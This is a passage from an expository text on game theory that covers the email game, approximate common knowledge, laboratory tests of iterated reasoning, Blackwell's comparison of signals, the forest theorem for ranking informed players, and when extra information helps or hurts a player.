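3. If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she thinks it 2/3 likely that Bob has received nothing and is holding back. Attacking would give her at most 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4, which is about −0.27. She holds back.
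4. If Bob has received one message and no more, he thinks it 2/3 likely that his reply got lost, which leaves Ann in the position described in step 3. His calculation is the same as hers, and he holds back.

Each step gives the next commander a reason to hold back, so neither ever attacks, even after a thousand messages. Holding back is the only rationalizable action, meaning the only one consistent with both commanders being rational and commonly believing that they are.

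More reliable messages do not help with these payoffs. If only 1% of messages got lost, the computers would send an average of 100 messages in good conditions. But a commander whose latest message had gone unanswered would still think it about 50.3% likely that the message itself was lost, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrives. The expected payoff from attacking would then be at most 0.4 − 0.503, or about −0.1. The argument works at every error rate above zero because a lone attacker loses more (0.6) than each commander gains from a joint attack (0.4). If a joint attack gained 0.6 and a lone attacker lost 0.4, sufficiently reliable messages would let the commanders attack together.

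Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that people would hold back after many messages. He suggested that the result seems paradoxical because the analysis relies on mathematical induction, which people do not use when they reason.

### Approximating common knowledge with probabilities

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced another way to weaken common knowledge, which keeps all its levels but requires less than certainty at each. A player *p*-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least *p*. The event is common *p*-belief if both players *p*-believe it, both *p*-believe that both do, and so on.

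An equivalent definition avoids the endless chain. An event F is *p*-evident if, whenever it occurs, both players give it a probability of at least *p*. An event E is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event F has occurred and, whenever F occurs, both players give E a probability of at least *p*.

Suppose in the email game Ann's computer sends only one message, which arrives 90% of the time, and Bob's computer sends no confirmation. The message's arrival is 0.9-evident, since Bob is certain of it when it happens and Ann thinks it 90% likely whenever conditions are good. Good conditions are therefore common 0.9-belief whenever the message arrives. The commanders now have an equilibrium in which Ann attacks when conditions are good and Bob attacks if he gets the message. Ann's average payoff from attacking is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3, and Bob's is 0.4. If Bob gets no message, he thinks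 bad conditions are about 91% likely and holds back.

If confirmations could continue endlessly with the same error rate, the commanders would never attack. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, points out that more information can reduce common *p*-belief, and gives an example with the same structure as the email game. When both commanders receive confirmations, each always thinks the exchange is more likely to have stopped at the earlier of the two points that commander cannot tell apart. For any *p* of one half or more, each further level of belief therefore requires at least one more message. Common *p*-belief requires every level, and no finite exchange has enough messages for that, so good conditions are never common *p*-belief.

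Common *p*-belief resolves the apparent discontinuity in one sense, because equilibria under common *p*-belief approximate equilibria under common knowledge as *p* approaches 1. Making the email system more reliable adds levels of mutual knowledge, but it never produces common *p*-belief with *p* as high as one half.

Results about almost common knowledge depend on how it is defined. Morris distinguishes common *p*-belief from iterated *p*-belief, in which Ann *p*-believes the event, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that he *p*-believes that she does, and so on. Each link concerns only one person's belief, whereas common *p*-belief requires both people's beliefs to hold together. The two definitions are equivalent when *p* = 1 but can differ when *p* is lower. In one of Morris's examples, Bob cannot rule out three equally likely states. In two of them Ann believes the event,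 and in a different two she believes that Bob believes it. Bob gives each of these facts a probability of 2/3, but only 1/3 to both being true, so the event is iterated 0.6-belief but not common 0.6-belief. Of the two, common *p*-belief determines whether equilibria survive a small departure from common knowledge.

In 2008, Martin Cripps, Jeffrey Ely, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that players eventually get close to common knowledge in this sense if they keep receiving signals about a fixed state, the signals are independent over time, and the possible states and signals are finite in number. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022) showed in *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures* that, in the long run, the group approaches common knowledge at the rate at which its slowest member learns the state. Correlation between the players' signals doesn't affect that rate.

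Frick and colleagues illustrate this with two investors who profit only if both back the successful project. After a few signals, each investor may benefit from predicting what the other has seen. With enough data, the accuracy of each investor's own signals matters much more than predicting the other's, because uncertainty about the other's beliefs disappears at least as fast as uncertainty about the project. The best way to improve coordination is then to give the worst-informed investor better information about the project.

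### Small changes in high-order beliefs

One might think that the email game is a special case. In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that its discontinuity is general. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, states their two main results:

- If a type has several rationalizable actions, then for each of those actions there are types with arbitrarily similar beliefs for whom it is the only rationalizable one.
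- Types with a single rationalizable action are typical. Some exist arbitrarily close to any type, and a small enough change in their beliefs leaves them with a single rationalizable action.

Here, two types have similar beliefs if their belief hierarchies nearly match up to some high level. Above that level, their beliefs can differ completely.

This can happen in the email game if we replace bad conditions with very easy ones, in which a joint attack gives each commander 1.2 and even a lone attacker gains 0.2. Ann's computer again sends a message only if conditions are merely good, and half of all messages get lost. In very easy conditions, Ann attacks whatever Bob does. If Bob receives nothing, he thinks very easy conditions are 2/3 likely, so attacking gives him an average of at least 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, she thinks it 2/3 likely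 that Bob has received nothing and is attacking. Attacking therefore gives her an average of at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.07. The same calculation applies at every later step, so both commanders always attack.

After a hundred messages, the commanders in both versions share the same first hundred or so levels of belief about the conditions, but they attack in one version and hold back in the other. An economist who observed only those levels could not tell the two versions apart.

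The theorem therefore undermines rules for choosing between equilibria. If a rule rejects a rationalizable action, there is a nearly identical model in which that action is the only rationalizable one. (Weinstein and Yildiz studied doubts about payoffs. Doubts about whether one player sees another's action are a separate problem.)

Weinstein and Yildiz assume that for every action there is a possible state in which it is the best choice whatever the others do. In an auction, even a bid that makes no sense under the rules would have to be the best choice in some possible state. The players then could not have common knowledge of the rules, or even that bidders prefer to pay less. Penta objects that this assumption is often too demanding.

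But Penta shows that much weaker assumptions can have the same effect. Suppose two people each propose a quantity of a public good, choosing from 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and get the average of their proposals. Both want the result to be as close as possible to an ideal quantity that neither knows for certain. Only 0 and 1 can be the best proposal regardless of what the other person proposes. Each of the other proposals can be the single best choice given some belief about the other person. For example, if the ideal is ¼ and the other person is sure to propose 0, the best proposal is ½. Chains of such beliefs are enough to produce the discontinuity for every proposal, without any artificial states.

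### Doubts about other people's reasoning

The chain of reasoning in the email game requires each commander to be confident at every level that the other is rational. In 2020, Weinstein, Germano and Zuazo-Garin replaced this common belief in rationality with a sequence of probabilities λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, …. λ₁ is a player's confidence that the other is rational, λ₂ is her confidence that the other has confidence λ₁ in her rationality, and so on.

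Germano and colleagues found that the discontinuity remains if confidence stays above a high enough threshold at every level. Suppose confidence is always 70% in the original email game. If a commander thinks it 2/3 likely that the other is in a position where a rational player would hold back, then the probability that the other holds back is at least 0.7 × 2/3, or about 47%. Attacking is unprofitable above 40%, so the argument continues through every message.

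If confidence falls towards zero at high levels, the discontinuity disappears. Once confidence is below 40%, the commander can no longer be sure that the other is at least 40% likely to hold back, so attacking may be reasonable. If confidence started at 90% and fell by a tenth of its value with each level, it would drop below 40% at the ninth. After enough messages, both attacking and holding back are rationalizable again, as they are under common knowledge. The commanders may then both attack, but the theory doesn't imply that they will.

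This fits Rubinstein's suspicion that the use of induction is at fault. But doubts about other people's rationality solve the problem only if they grow as the reasoning gets longer. A constant doubt of 30% leaves the email game's result unchanged.

### Testing the reasoning in a laboratory

The dirty-faces game is a convenient test because the two-player version takes only two steps to solve. A player who sees a clean face should claim at once, and a player who sees a dirty face should wait once, then claim if the other player also waited. In Roberto Weber's 2001 experiment, about half the subjects failed to complete the second step, even though they were students at Caltech, where many people are good at logic puzzles. Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan published a larger experiment in 2007, in which 42 people played 14 rounds of the two-player game. Of those who saw a dirty face, 21% claimed in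 the first period, when they could not yet know their own type. Among those who saw a dirty face and reached the second period, 61.8% claimed.

Lin recruited 118 students at the University of California, Irvine, and had each play 12 games with randomly chosen partners. Players were "red" or "white" rather than dirty or clean, and at least one player in each pair was always red. A correct claim in the first period earned 100 points, and a wrong one lost the player between 250 and 667 points, depending on the game. Both amounts shrank with each period of waiting, and each game lasted at most five periods.

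Sixty students played period by period and saw whether their partner had waited. The other 58 chose a complete plan at the start, such as "claim in period 2 if the game gets that far", and a computer carried it out. Under standard equilibrium theory, this difference should not affect behaviour.

| Behaviour | Playing period by period | Choosing a plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed in period 1 after seeing a clean face | Over 80% | Over 80% |
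| Claimed in period 2 after seeing a dirty face, if the game got that far | 60.0% | 22.3% |
| Always waited after seeing a dirty face | 13.9% | 36.7% |

Most students could therefore draw a direct conclusion from the other player's face. Far fewer acted on a conclusion that depended on the other player's reasoning, especially when they had to imagine the other player waiting rather than see it. The email game requires the same kind of reasoning over an unlimited number of steps. These results make it hard to believe that people stay highly confident in each other's reasoning at every level, although the experiment measured choices, not confidence. Doubts about other people cannot be the whole explanation, since later experiments found similar failures when subjects played against perfectly rational computer opponents.

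Lin explains the results with a model in which some players choose at random, and the rest best respond to the belief that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do. Under this model, seeing a partner wait is only partial evidence of a player's own color. Suppose Ann sees a red partner, thinks her own chance of being red is 2/3, and believes that half of all players toss a coin to choose between waiting and claiming. If her partner waits, her probability of being red rises to about 86%, whereas under common belief in rationality it would rise to 100%. If the penalty for a wrong claim is large, she may prefer to wait for more evidence.

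When players choose complete plans, a random player picks one of six, only one of which is to claim in the first period. Random players therefore wait more often, so waiting is weaker evidence of careful reasoning. This could explain why fewer students planned to claim in period 2.

Before the experiment, Lin used Bayer and Chan's data to predict how much the two formats would differ under six combinations of rewards and discounting. In one, the predicted and actual gaps in second-period claims were both 31 percentage points. In another, the model predicted that claims would be 19 points less common when students played period by period, but they were 43 points more common. The model fitted the data better than the two main alternatives Lin considered, but it underestimated how much seeing the other player wait helps people.

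## Can players always be ranked so that those above know all that those below know?

A player can have more accurate information than another without observing everything the other observes. With only two players, it is always possible for the one with more accurate information to also observe everything the other observes. With four or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to know all that the players below them know, even if accuracy improves at every step up.

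### More accurate information

Suppose an oil field is equally likely to contain oil or be dry. Ann's survey is right three times in four, whether or not there is oil, and Bob's is right two times in three. A favourable result raises Ann's probability of oil to 3/4, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1/4. Bob's probability moves only to 2/3 or 1/3.

Economists call Ann's survey more informative than Bob's if it is at least as useful in every one-person decision about the state. This ranking is Blackwell's order, after the statistician David Blackwell, who studied it in the early 1950s. For example, suppose a successful well earns $10 million and the driller can decline to drill:

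| Loss from a dry well | Expected profit with Ann's survey | Expected profit with Bob's survey |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.5 million | $1.67 million |
| $25 million | $0.63 million | 0 |
| $40 million | 0 | 0 |

If a dry well loses $25 million, drilling is worthwhile only when the probability of oil is above 71%, and Bob's survey can never raise the probability that high. If a dry well loses $40 million, the threshold is 80%, and neither survey is useful.

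Nobody can check every possible decision, but there are two equivalent tests. The first is whether Bob's survey is a garbling of Ann's, which means that adding random errors to hers would produce a survey like his. If someone reversed her result whenever a die showed six, the reported result would be right 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 2/3 of the time. Ann could roll the die herself and do whatever Bob would have done, so she can always do at least as well as he can.

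The other test is whether Ann's beliefs are a mean-preserving spread of Bob's, meaning that each of Bob's beliefs can be split into beliefs of Ann's that average to it. Bob's 1/3 splits into 1/4 with probability 5/6 and 3/4 with probability 1/6, and his 2/3 splits into the same two beliefs with the probabilities reversed. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes this test for two states. *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* (Green and Stokey, 1978) points out that the ranking does not depend on how likely oil was beforehand, as long as both states were possible.

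Blackwell's order leaves many signals unranked. Suppose one test detects oil in half of the fields that have it and never reports oil in a dry field, while another identifies half of the dry fields and never reports that a field with oil is dry. A driller who needs to be almost certain of oil should prefer the first test, while one who would drill unless almost certain that the field was dry should prefer the second.

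### Observing everything another player observes

The accuracy of two surveys does not determine how their results are related. Ann's and Bob's surveyors might work independently. Alternatively, Bob might receive a copy of Ann's result that a careless clerk reverses at random one time in six, while Ann sees both the original and the copy. Out of 48 fields, half of them with oil, the typical results would be:

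| Ann's result | Bob's result | Independent surveys: fields with oil / dry fields | Careless copy: fields with oil / dry fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 12 / 2 | 15 / 5 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 4 / 6 | 1 / 3 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 2 / 12 | 5 / 15 |

In both arrangements, Ann's result is right for 36 fields and Bob's for 32. But Ann's signal refines Bob's only with the careless copy, because there she sees his result as well as her own. His result does not change her estimate, so if hers is favourable, the probability of oil is 75% whatever the clerk wrote. If the surveys are independent, learning that his was unfavourable would lower that probability to 60%.

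Partitions can represent both arrangements. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, add to each state a random number between 0 and 1, which stands for everything that might make a survey go wrong. If a survey is right 70% of the time, its result might be favourable when the number is below 0.7 in a field with oil, or below 0.3 in a dry one. Defining every survey by the same random number determines both how accurate each one is and how often their results agree.

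A refinement is always more informative, because a player can ignore the extra details. But a more informative signal is not always a refinement, as the independent surveys show. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a more extreme example, in which one signal reveals the state and another has ten equally likely results unrelated to it. If Ann knows whether there is oil and Bob has only drawn a random number from one to ten, her signal is as informative as possible about the oil, but it does not refine his because she does not know his number.

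### What the players know about each other's beliefs

With the careless copy, Ann knows Bob's whole tower of beliefs, since all of it depends on the result he has seen.

Bob is less certain about Ann. Of the 24 fields where his copy is favourable, Ann's own result is favourable for 20 and unfavourable for 4. So he thinks there is a 5/6 chance that her probability of oil is 3/4 and a 1/6 chance that it is 1/4. The weighted average is 2/3, which is his own probability of oil.

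The two numbers are equal because Ann has all of Bob's information and more. If Bob expected her extra information to raise her probability of oil on average, he should already have raised his own. Whenever one player knows everything another knows, the less informed player's belief must equal the average belief he expects the other to hold.

This fails when the surveys are independent. If Bob's result is favourable, he expects Ann's probability of oil to average only 54%, because she has not seen the evidence that raised his to 67%. The difference can affect how they play, but whether a higher rank raises Ann's payoff depends on the game.

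### Two players can always be ranked

Green and Stokey proved that the method of the careless copy works whenever one signal is more informative than the other. The less informative signal is equivalent to the more informative one with random errors added. So we can generate the lower player's signal by adding those errors and then show the result to the higher player too. The errors are unrelated to the state, so seeing them does not change her beliefs about it.

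The higher player may have to distinguish more results than before. If both original signals have two possible results, she generally needs four, as in the table of oil fields. Green and Stokey give a numerical example in which three are not enough.

The theorem makes some proofs easier, because partitions are simpler to work with than random errors. But it shows only that a more accurately informed player *could* know everything the other player knows, and she does not know all of it when the surveyors work independently.

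### Chains, trees and diamonds

Brooks and colleagues asked whether the same is true of larger groups. Suppose we fix how often each player will hold each possible belief about the state, so that every player's information is more informative than that of anyone ranked below. Can we always find signals that produce these beliefs and also let each player observe everything that lower-ranked players observe?

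In a chain, where Ann ranks above Bob, Bob above Carol and Carol above Dan, we can always choose signals so that each player knows all that those below know. We start with any signal that gives Dan the right beliefs. By Green and Stokey's theorem, some refinement of Dan's signal gives Carol the right beliefs, some refinement of Carol's does the same for Bob, and some refinement of Bob's does the same for Ann.

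A tree is harder. Suppose Ann ranks above Bob, who ranks above Carol, and Ann also ranks above Dan, who is unranked against the other two. We can start with Dan and move up to Ann, but then we have to move down to Bob, which can fail if Ann's signal is already fixed. If she sees only one survey with two possible results, the only signals it refines are the survey itself and no information, so Bob can't be given an intermediate signal that is right two times in three.

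The solution is to give Bob a copy of Ann's signal with random errors, and to let Ann see that copy too. Carol then gets a copy of Bob's signal with further errors, and Ann and Bob both see her copy. Seeing a lower-ranked player's copy doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the state, so everyone still has the intended beliefs.

A diamond can make the task impossible. Ann ranks above both Bob and Carol, who are unranked against each other, and both of them rank above Dan. Brooks and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, which we can again take to be oil and no oil. The table shows how many times in eight each player holds each belief:

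| Probability of oil | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | – | – | 2 | – | – | 3 |
| Bob | – | 4 | 1 | – | – | – | 3 |
| Carol | 3 | – | – | – | 1 | 4 | – |
| Dan | – | 4 | – | – | – | 4 | – |

The players' accuracy fits the ranking. Bob's beliefs are a mean-preserving spread of Dan's, because they result from splitting Dan's 5/6 into 1/3 one time in four and 1 three times in four. Splitting Dan's 1/6 into 0 and 2/3 in a similar way gives Carol's beliefs. Ann's beliefs are a spread of both Bob's and Carol's.

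Now suppose everyone also observes everything that the players below observe. Each player's belief must then equal the average belief of any higher-ranked player, given what the lower-ranked player knows. Consider the cases where Dan's probability of oil is 1/6. Reasoning through Bob leads to the conclusion that Ann is never certain of oil:

1. Bob's beliefs must average 1/6 in these cases. He never holds a lower belief, so his is always exactly 1/6.
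2. Whenever Bob is certain of oil, Ann's beliefs must average 1, so she is certain too. Each of them is certain three times in eight, so Ann is certain only when Bob is.
3. Bob is not certain when Dan's belief is 1/6, so neither is Ann.

Reasoning through Carol leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. When Dan's belief is 5/6, Carol's beliefs must average 5/6. She never holds a higher belief, so hers is always exactly 5/6. She and Dan each hold this belief four times in eight, so she never holds it when his is 1/6.
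2. When Dan's belief is 1/6, Carol's must therefore be 0 or 2/3. For her beliefs to average 1/6, she must hold 2/3 a quarter of the time.
3. When Carol's belief is 2/3, Ann's beliefs must average 2/3. Certainty is the only belief above 2/3 that Ann ever holds, so she is sometimes certain of oil.

Since Ann cannot be both never certain and sometimes certain, no signals satisfy all the requirements. Removing either Bob or Carol would leave three players who form a chain, and signals could then satisfy the requirements.

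The argument relies only on the rule about average beliefs, so the ranking would be impossible even under weaker requirements. Each player might only have to know the beliefs of those below her, or only have to know enough that seeing a lower-ranked player's signal would not change her beliefs.

### The forest theorem

Brooks and colleagues found that a hierarchy avoids this problem exactly when its diagram is a forest, meaning that there is at most one path between any two players. The diagram has a line between two players whenever one ranks above the other and nobody ranks between them. Chains and trees are forests, but a diamond is not, because one path from Ann to Dan goes through Bob and another through Carol.

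The theorem states that suitable signals exist for every choice of beliefs that fits the ranking if and only if the drawing is a forest, meaning it has no loops. Every hierarchy of three or fewer players meets this condition, because a loop takes at least four players.

To prove that forests always work, we add the players one at a time, in an order that connects each new player to at most one player already included. If the new player ranks above that player, we get a signal for them from Green and Stokey's theorem. If the new player ranks below, we give them a copy of that player's signal with random errors and show the copy to everyone above. When the drawing contains a loop, we eventually have to add a player connected to two players already included, and neither method can satisfy both connections.

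Proving that every loop causes a failure takes a further argument. Brooks and colleagues show that any hierarchy with a loop contains one of two basic patterns. One consists of two or more separate paths between the same top and bottom players, as in the diamond. The other is a "crown", in which a father and a mother both rank above a son and a daughter. Each pattern has a choice of beliefs that no signals can produce. They extend the failure to the whole hierarchy by giving full information to every player outside the pattern who ranks above someone in it, and none to the other outsiders.

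Their example for the crown has three states. The son sometimes learns about one state and the daughter about another, and each child learns nothing half the time. The mother's beliefs imply that exactly one child learns something on each occasion, while the father's imply that either both do or neither does. The parents cannot both know everything the children know.

When there are only two states, players in a crown can always be ranked so that those above know all that those below know. In this case, there is a least informative signal among those more informative than both children's. Brooks and colleagues give this signal to an imaginary tutor who ranks below the parents and above the children. All lines now pass through the tutor, so the drawing becomes a forest. The forest condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary with two states, and Brooks and colleagues left open what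 the exact condition is.

Some choices of beliefs are possible even when there is a loop. Suppose Dan passes his survey to Bob and Carol, each of them adds a new survey, and both pass everything to Ann. The four players form a diamond, and each knows everything that the players below know. Conflicts can arise only when someone first decides how well informed each player should be and then looks for signals to match.

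### Managers and their subordinates

An organisation may face this problem when it decides how much to tell its members about, for example, its overall performance or their chances of promotion. Brooks and colleagues note that telling everyone everything is often not the best policy. But an organisation might still want managers to be able to see everything their subordinates can.

If nobody has more than one direct superior, the organisation chart is a forest. The organisation can then choose how accurately to inform each person, and suitable signals will exist as long as superiors get more informative signals than their subordinates. It doesn't have to work out the signals themselves if its aims depend only on how much each person knows about the state, but it has to choose them too if it also cares what people believe about their colleagues' beliefs.

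Suppose instead that Ann is a chief executive with two middle managers, Bob and Carol, who jointly supervise Dan. The organisation might have good reasons to want the beliefs in the diamond example, but it could not produce them while giving each manager full access. It could give up part of this plan by telling Ann the true state as well as everything the others see, which would work because Bob, Carol and Dan form a tree on their own. It could instead tell Dan nothing, or stop giving Carol access to his information.

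### Judging reactions to several sources

The theorem also affects how an observer can judge whether someone reacts rationally to information. Suppose a forecaster uses up to three sources to estimate the probability of oil. The observer does not know how reliable the sources are or how they are related, but has recorded how often the forecaster gives each estimate when using each combination of sources.

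If the forecaster follows Bayes' rule, her record must satisfy two conditions. Her average probability must be the same whichever sources she uses, and adding a source must either spread out her beliefs or leave their distribution unchanged. With only two sources, any record that satisfies both conditions is consistent with Bayes' rule. Brooks and colleagues show that with three or more sources, some records satisfy both conditions but violate the rule.

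The diamond provides an example. Suppose the forecaster's sources are a survey and two maps. With the survey alone, her beliefs follow Dan's pattern. Adding the first map gives Bob's pattern, adding the second instead gives Carol's, and adding both gives Ann's. Without the survey, she always says 1/2. Her average belief is 1/2 in every case, and no added source makes her beliefs less spread out. But no survey and maps could produce these beliefs, because anyone who sees the survey and a map also sees everything the survey alone would show, so the impossible diamond would have to exist.

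An observer who checked only the two conditions would wrongly conclude that this forecaster could be rational. A forecaster who violated either condition would still be making an error. Brooks and colleagues did not provide a complete test for three or more sources, and even such a test would need records for every combination of sources.

### Comparing signals when people have other information

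Blackwell's order assumes that the signal is a person's only source of information, so it can be a poor guide for someone who already knows something. Suppose a driller has seen Ann's survey and can get either a second copy of it or Bob's independent survey. Ann's survey is more informative than Bob's, but a second copy adds nothing, while Bob's could be valuable. If a dry well loses $40 million, Ann's survey alone never justifies drilling. When both surveys are favourable, 12 out of 14 fields contain oil, and drilling earns an average of about $2.9 million.

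Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, identify when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of what a person wants or what other signals she has. Every possible result of the better signal must reveal either the state or the other signal's result, a condition they call "reveal-or-refine".

Every refinement satisfies the condition, but so do some other signals. For example, Ann might learn Bob's survey result for half of all fields and only whether there is oil for the rest. She then either has his information or does not need it to decide whether to drill. Two independent surveys, one right three times in four and the other two times in three, do not satisfy the condition, because the better survey's result never reveals whether there is oil or what the other survey showed.

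*Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) extends the comparison to decisions that unfold over time. It adapts an example in which a person prefers to see the less accurate of these two surveys first. In the oil case, suppose the prior probability of oil is 80%, and drilling is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 10/11, or about 91%. A driller who sees both surveys should drill only if both are favourable. If the first is unfavourable, she can stop at once. If it is favourable and waiting costs little enough, she waits for the other.

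The more accurate survey is favourable 65% of the time and the less accurate one 60%. Her final decision is the same in either order, so starting with the less accurate survey saves her the wait on one field in 20. This reversal cannot happen if the better signal satisfies reveal-or-refine. A driller who saw the better signal first would then know either the state or what the other signal would show, so she could copy any plan that starts with the other signal. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that, for a stream of information over time, the condition has to hold in every period.

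Reveal-or-refine ranks signals by their value to someone deciding alone. In a game, a player may also need to predict what others will do. If Ann knows that a field contains oil but has not seen Bob's survey, she does not know how much he thinks the field is worth, so she may misjudge his bid.

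## When does knowing more about the payoffs help, and when does it hurt?

Free information cannot lower the average payoff of someone who decides alone, because she can always ignore it. A player in a game can also ignore what she has learned, but the other players may change their actions because they expect her to use it, and this can leave her worse off.

For a single decision-maker, let u(a | s) be the expected payoff from action a after signal s, which occurs with probability p(s). Without the signal, she has to choose one action for every case. With it, she can choose a separate action for each signal:

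$$\max_a\sum_s p(s)\,u(a\mid s)\;\le\;\sum_s p(s)\,\max_a u(a\mid s)$$

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the value of the information. It is zero if the signal would never change her choice. For example, the driller who would lose $40 million on a dry well would not drill whatever a single survey showed, because the loss is so large. The inequality holds only on average, since a favourable survey can still lead someone to drill a dry well.

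In games, it helps to separate three questions:

- Does a player gain from learning more if nobody else knows that she has learned it?
- Does she gain if the others do know?
- Does a better-informed player earn more than a worse-informed one?

Secretly learning more about the payoffs cannot hurt a player on average, because the others follow the same plans as before and the player faces a one-person decision. The answers to the other two questions depend on the game.

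### Learning in secret and learning openly

A well-known example comes from Martin Osborne's textbook, and the lecture notes *Game theory lecture 6* (2012) retell it. There are two equally likely states. Bob chooses top or bottom. At the same time, Ann either plays safe or bets on one of the states. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Ann plays safe | Ann bets on the true state | Ann bets on the wrong state |
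|---|---|---|---|
| Bob plays top | Ann 0.2, Bob 1 | Ann 0.3, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Bob plays bottom | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 3, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

If neither player knows the state, a bet is right only half the time. Betting earns Ann an average of 0.15 against top and 1.5 against bottom, so she does better playing safe in both cases. Bob therefore plays bottom.

If Ann knows the state, betting on it is her best action whatever Bob does. If Bob knows that she knows the state, he expects to get nothing from bottom, so he plays top. But if she learned the state in secret, he still plays bottom.

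| What Ann knows | Bob's action | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the state | Bottom | 2 | 2 |
| The state, in secret | Bottom | 3 | 0 |
| The state, and Bob knows this | Top | 0.3 | 1 |

Bob has no reason to believe Ann if she promises to play safe, because once she knows the state, betting earns her more whichever action he takes. To solve the problem, she would have to avoid learning the state, and Bob would have to see that she had not learned it.

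Now suppose Bob thinks Ann knows the state with probability q. Bottom earns him an average of 2(1 − q), so he plays it as long as q is below one half. If q is correct, Ann's average payoff rises from 2 towards 2.5 as q approaches one half, then drops to about 0.25 when Bob switches to top. Bob's belief about what Ann knows causes this drop. At every q, knowing the state still raises her payoff, from 2 to 3 when Bob plays bottom and from 0.2 to 0.3 when he plays top.

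When everyone knows whether Ann is informed, informing her also changes what Bob knows. Neyman (1991) made this point in general in *The Positive Value of Information*. He argued that the situations in which Ann is and is not informed should be treated as parts of one larger game, and showed that refining only one player's information within it cannot make her worse off in equilibrium. The harm to Ann therefore comes from the change in Bob's information, and she should still prefer not to look if he will find out whether she has.

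The effect in Osborne's example also occurs in other games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) derives general conditions under which a player's expected payoff rises when she has less information, and others under which everyone's payoff rises when everyone has less. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that a receiver does not always benefit from doing her own research before she hears from a better-informed sender, even if she has only two actions to choose from.

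### Rivals and partners

Open learning can also be harmless. In the duopoly with a private cost, firm 1 produces 3 units whether or not firm 2's managers know their own cost. Firm 2 therefore gains 2.25 from learning its cost, either openly or in secret.

Basar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, studied a duopoly in which the firms are uncertain about demand, which matters to both of them. Better information raised a firm's own average profit and lowered its rival's. For a simple version, suppose production costs nothing and the price is either 15 or 9 minus total output, with equal probability:

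| Who knows demand | Firm 1's output if demand is high / low | Firm 2's output if demand is high / low | Firm 1's average profit | Firm 2's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 2 only | 4 / 4 | 5.5 / 2.5 | 16 | 18.25 |
| Both firms | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 17 | 17 |

When firm 1 learns about demand too, firm 2 loses 1.25. In the duopoly with a private cost, firm 2 gained when firm 1 learned the cost, because firm 1's response raised the price when firm 2 had the most to sell. Here firm 1's response lowers the price at such times, because it produces more when demand is high. (Firm 1 loses nothing in the table when firm 2 alone learns, because firm 1 knows nothing about demand. In Basar and Ho's model each firm has at least a noisy signal, so a rival's better information always hurts.)

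Basar and Ho found the opposite pattern when two players share a goal but each also wants to limit their own effort. Suppose Ann and Bob share a greenhouse that is equally likely to be one degree too warm or one degree too cold. Each can adjust the temperature, and each wants to minimize the square of the remaining error plus the square of their own adjustment.

| Who knows the temperature | Ann's correction | Bob's correction | Ann's cost | Bob's cost |
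|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann only | 1/2 degree | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1/3 degree | 1/3 degree | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Ann's knowledge helps Bob more than it helps her, because she does all the work. Basar and Ho proved that in their model, when the players are otherwise identical, a small improvement in one player's information lowers the other's cost by more than her own, and the better-informed player has the higher cost. They called this the "odd couple" effect, after Neil Simon's comedy.

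### Why extra information cannot hurt in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it, even if her opponent knows that she has it. Let v be Ann's equilibrium payoff before she receives the extra signal. The proof has three steps:

1. Bob's equilibrium plan is a best response to Ann's, and his gain is her loss. Any other plan of his would therefore give her at least v, so her plan guarantees her v whatever he does.
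2. After receiving the extra signal, Ann can still follow her old plan. Bob has the same plans available as before, so her old plan still guarantees her v.
3. In any new equilibrium, Ann's plan is a best response to Bob's. It must earn her at least as much as her old plan would, which is at least v.

The same reasoning explains why learning the state hurts Ann in Osborne's example. It raises the payoff she can guarantee herself from 0.2 to 0.3. But when she was uninformed she earned 2, far more than her guarantee, because it was in Bob's interest to play bottom. In a zero-sum game, an opponent never leaves her with more than her guarantee, so she has no surplus to lose.

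A penalty kick provides an example. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right. If they choose different sides, the kicker scores. If they choose the same side, he scores half the time when the shot goes with the wind and never when it goes against it. The wind is equally likely to blow either way. In equilibrium, the chance of a goal is:

| | Goalkeeper does not know the wind | Goalkeeper knows the wind |
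|---|---|---|
| Kicker does not know the wind | 62.5% | 50% |
| Kicker knows the wind | 75% | 66.7% |

Each player gains from learning the wind, whether or not the other knows it. The kicker gains 12.5 percentage points if the goalkeeper doesn't know it and 16.7 if the goalkeeper does.

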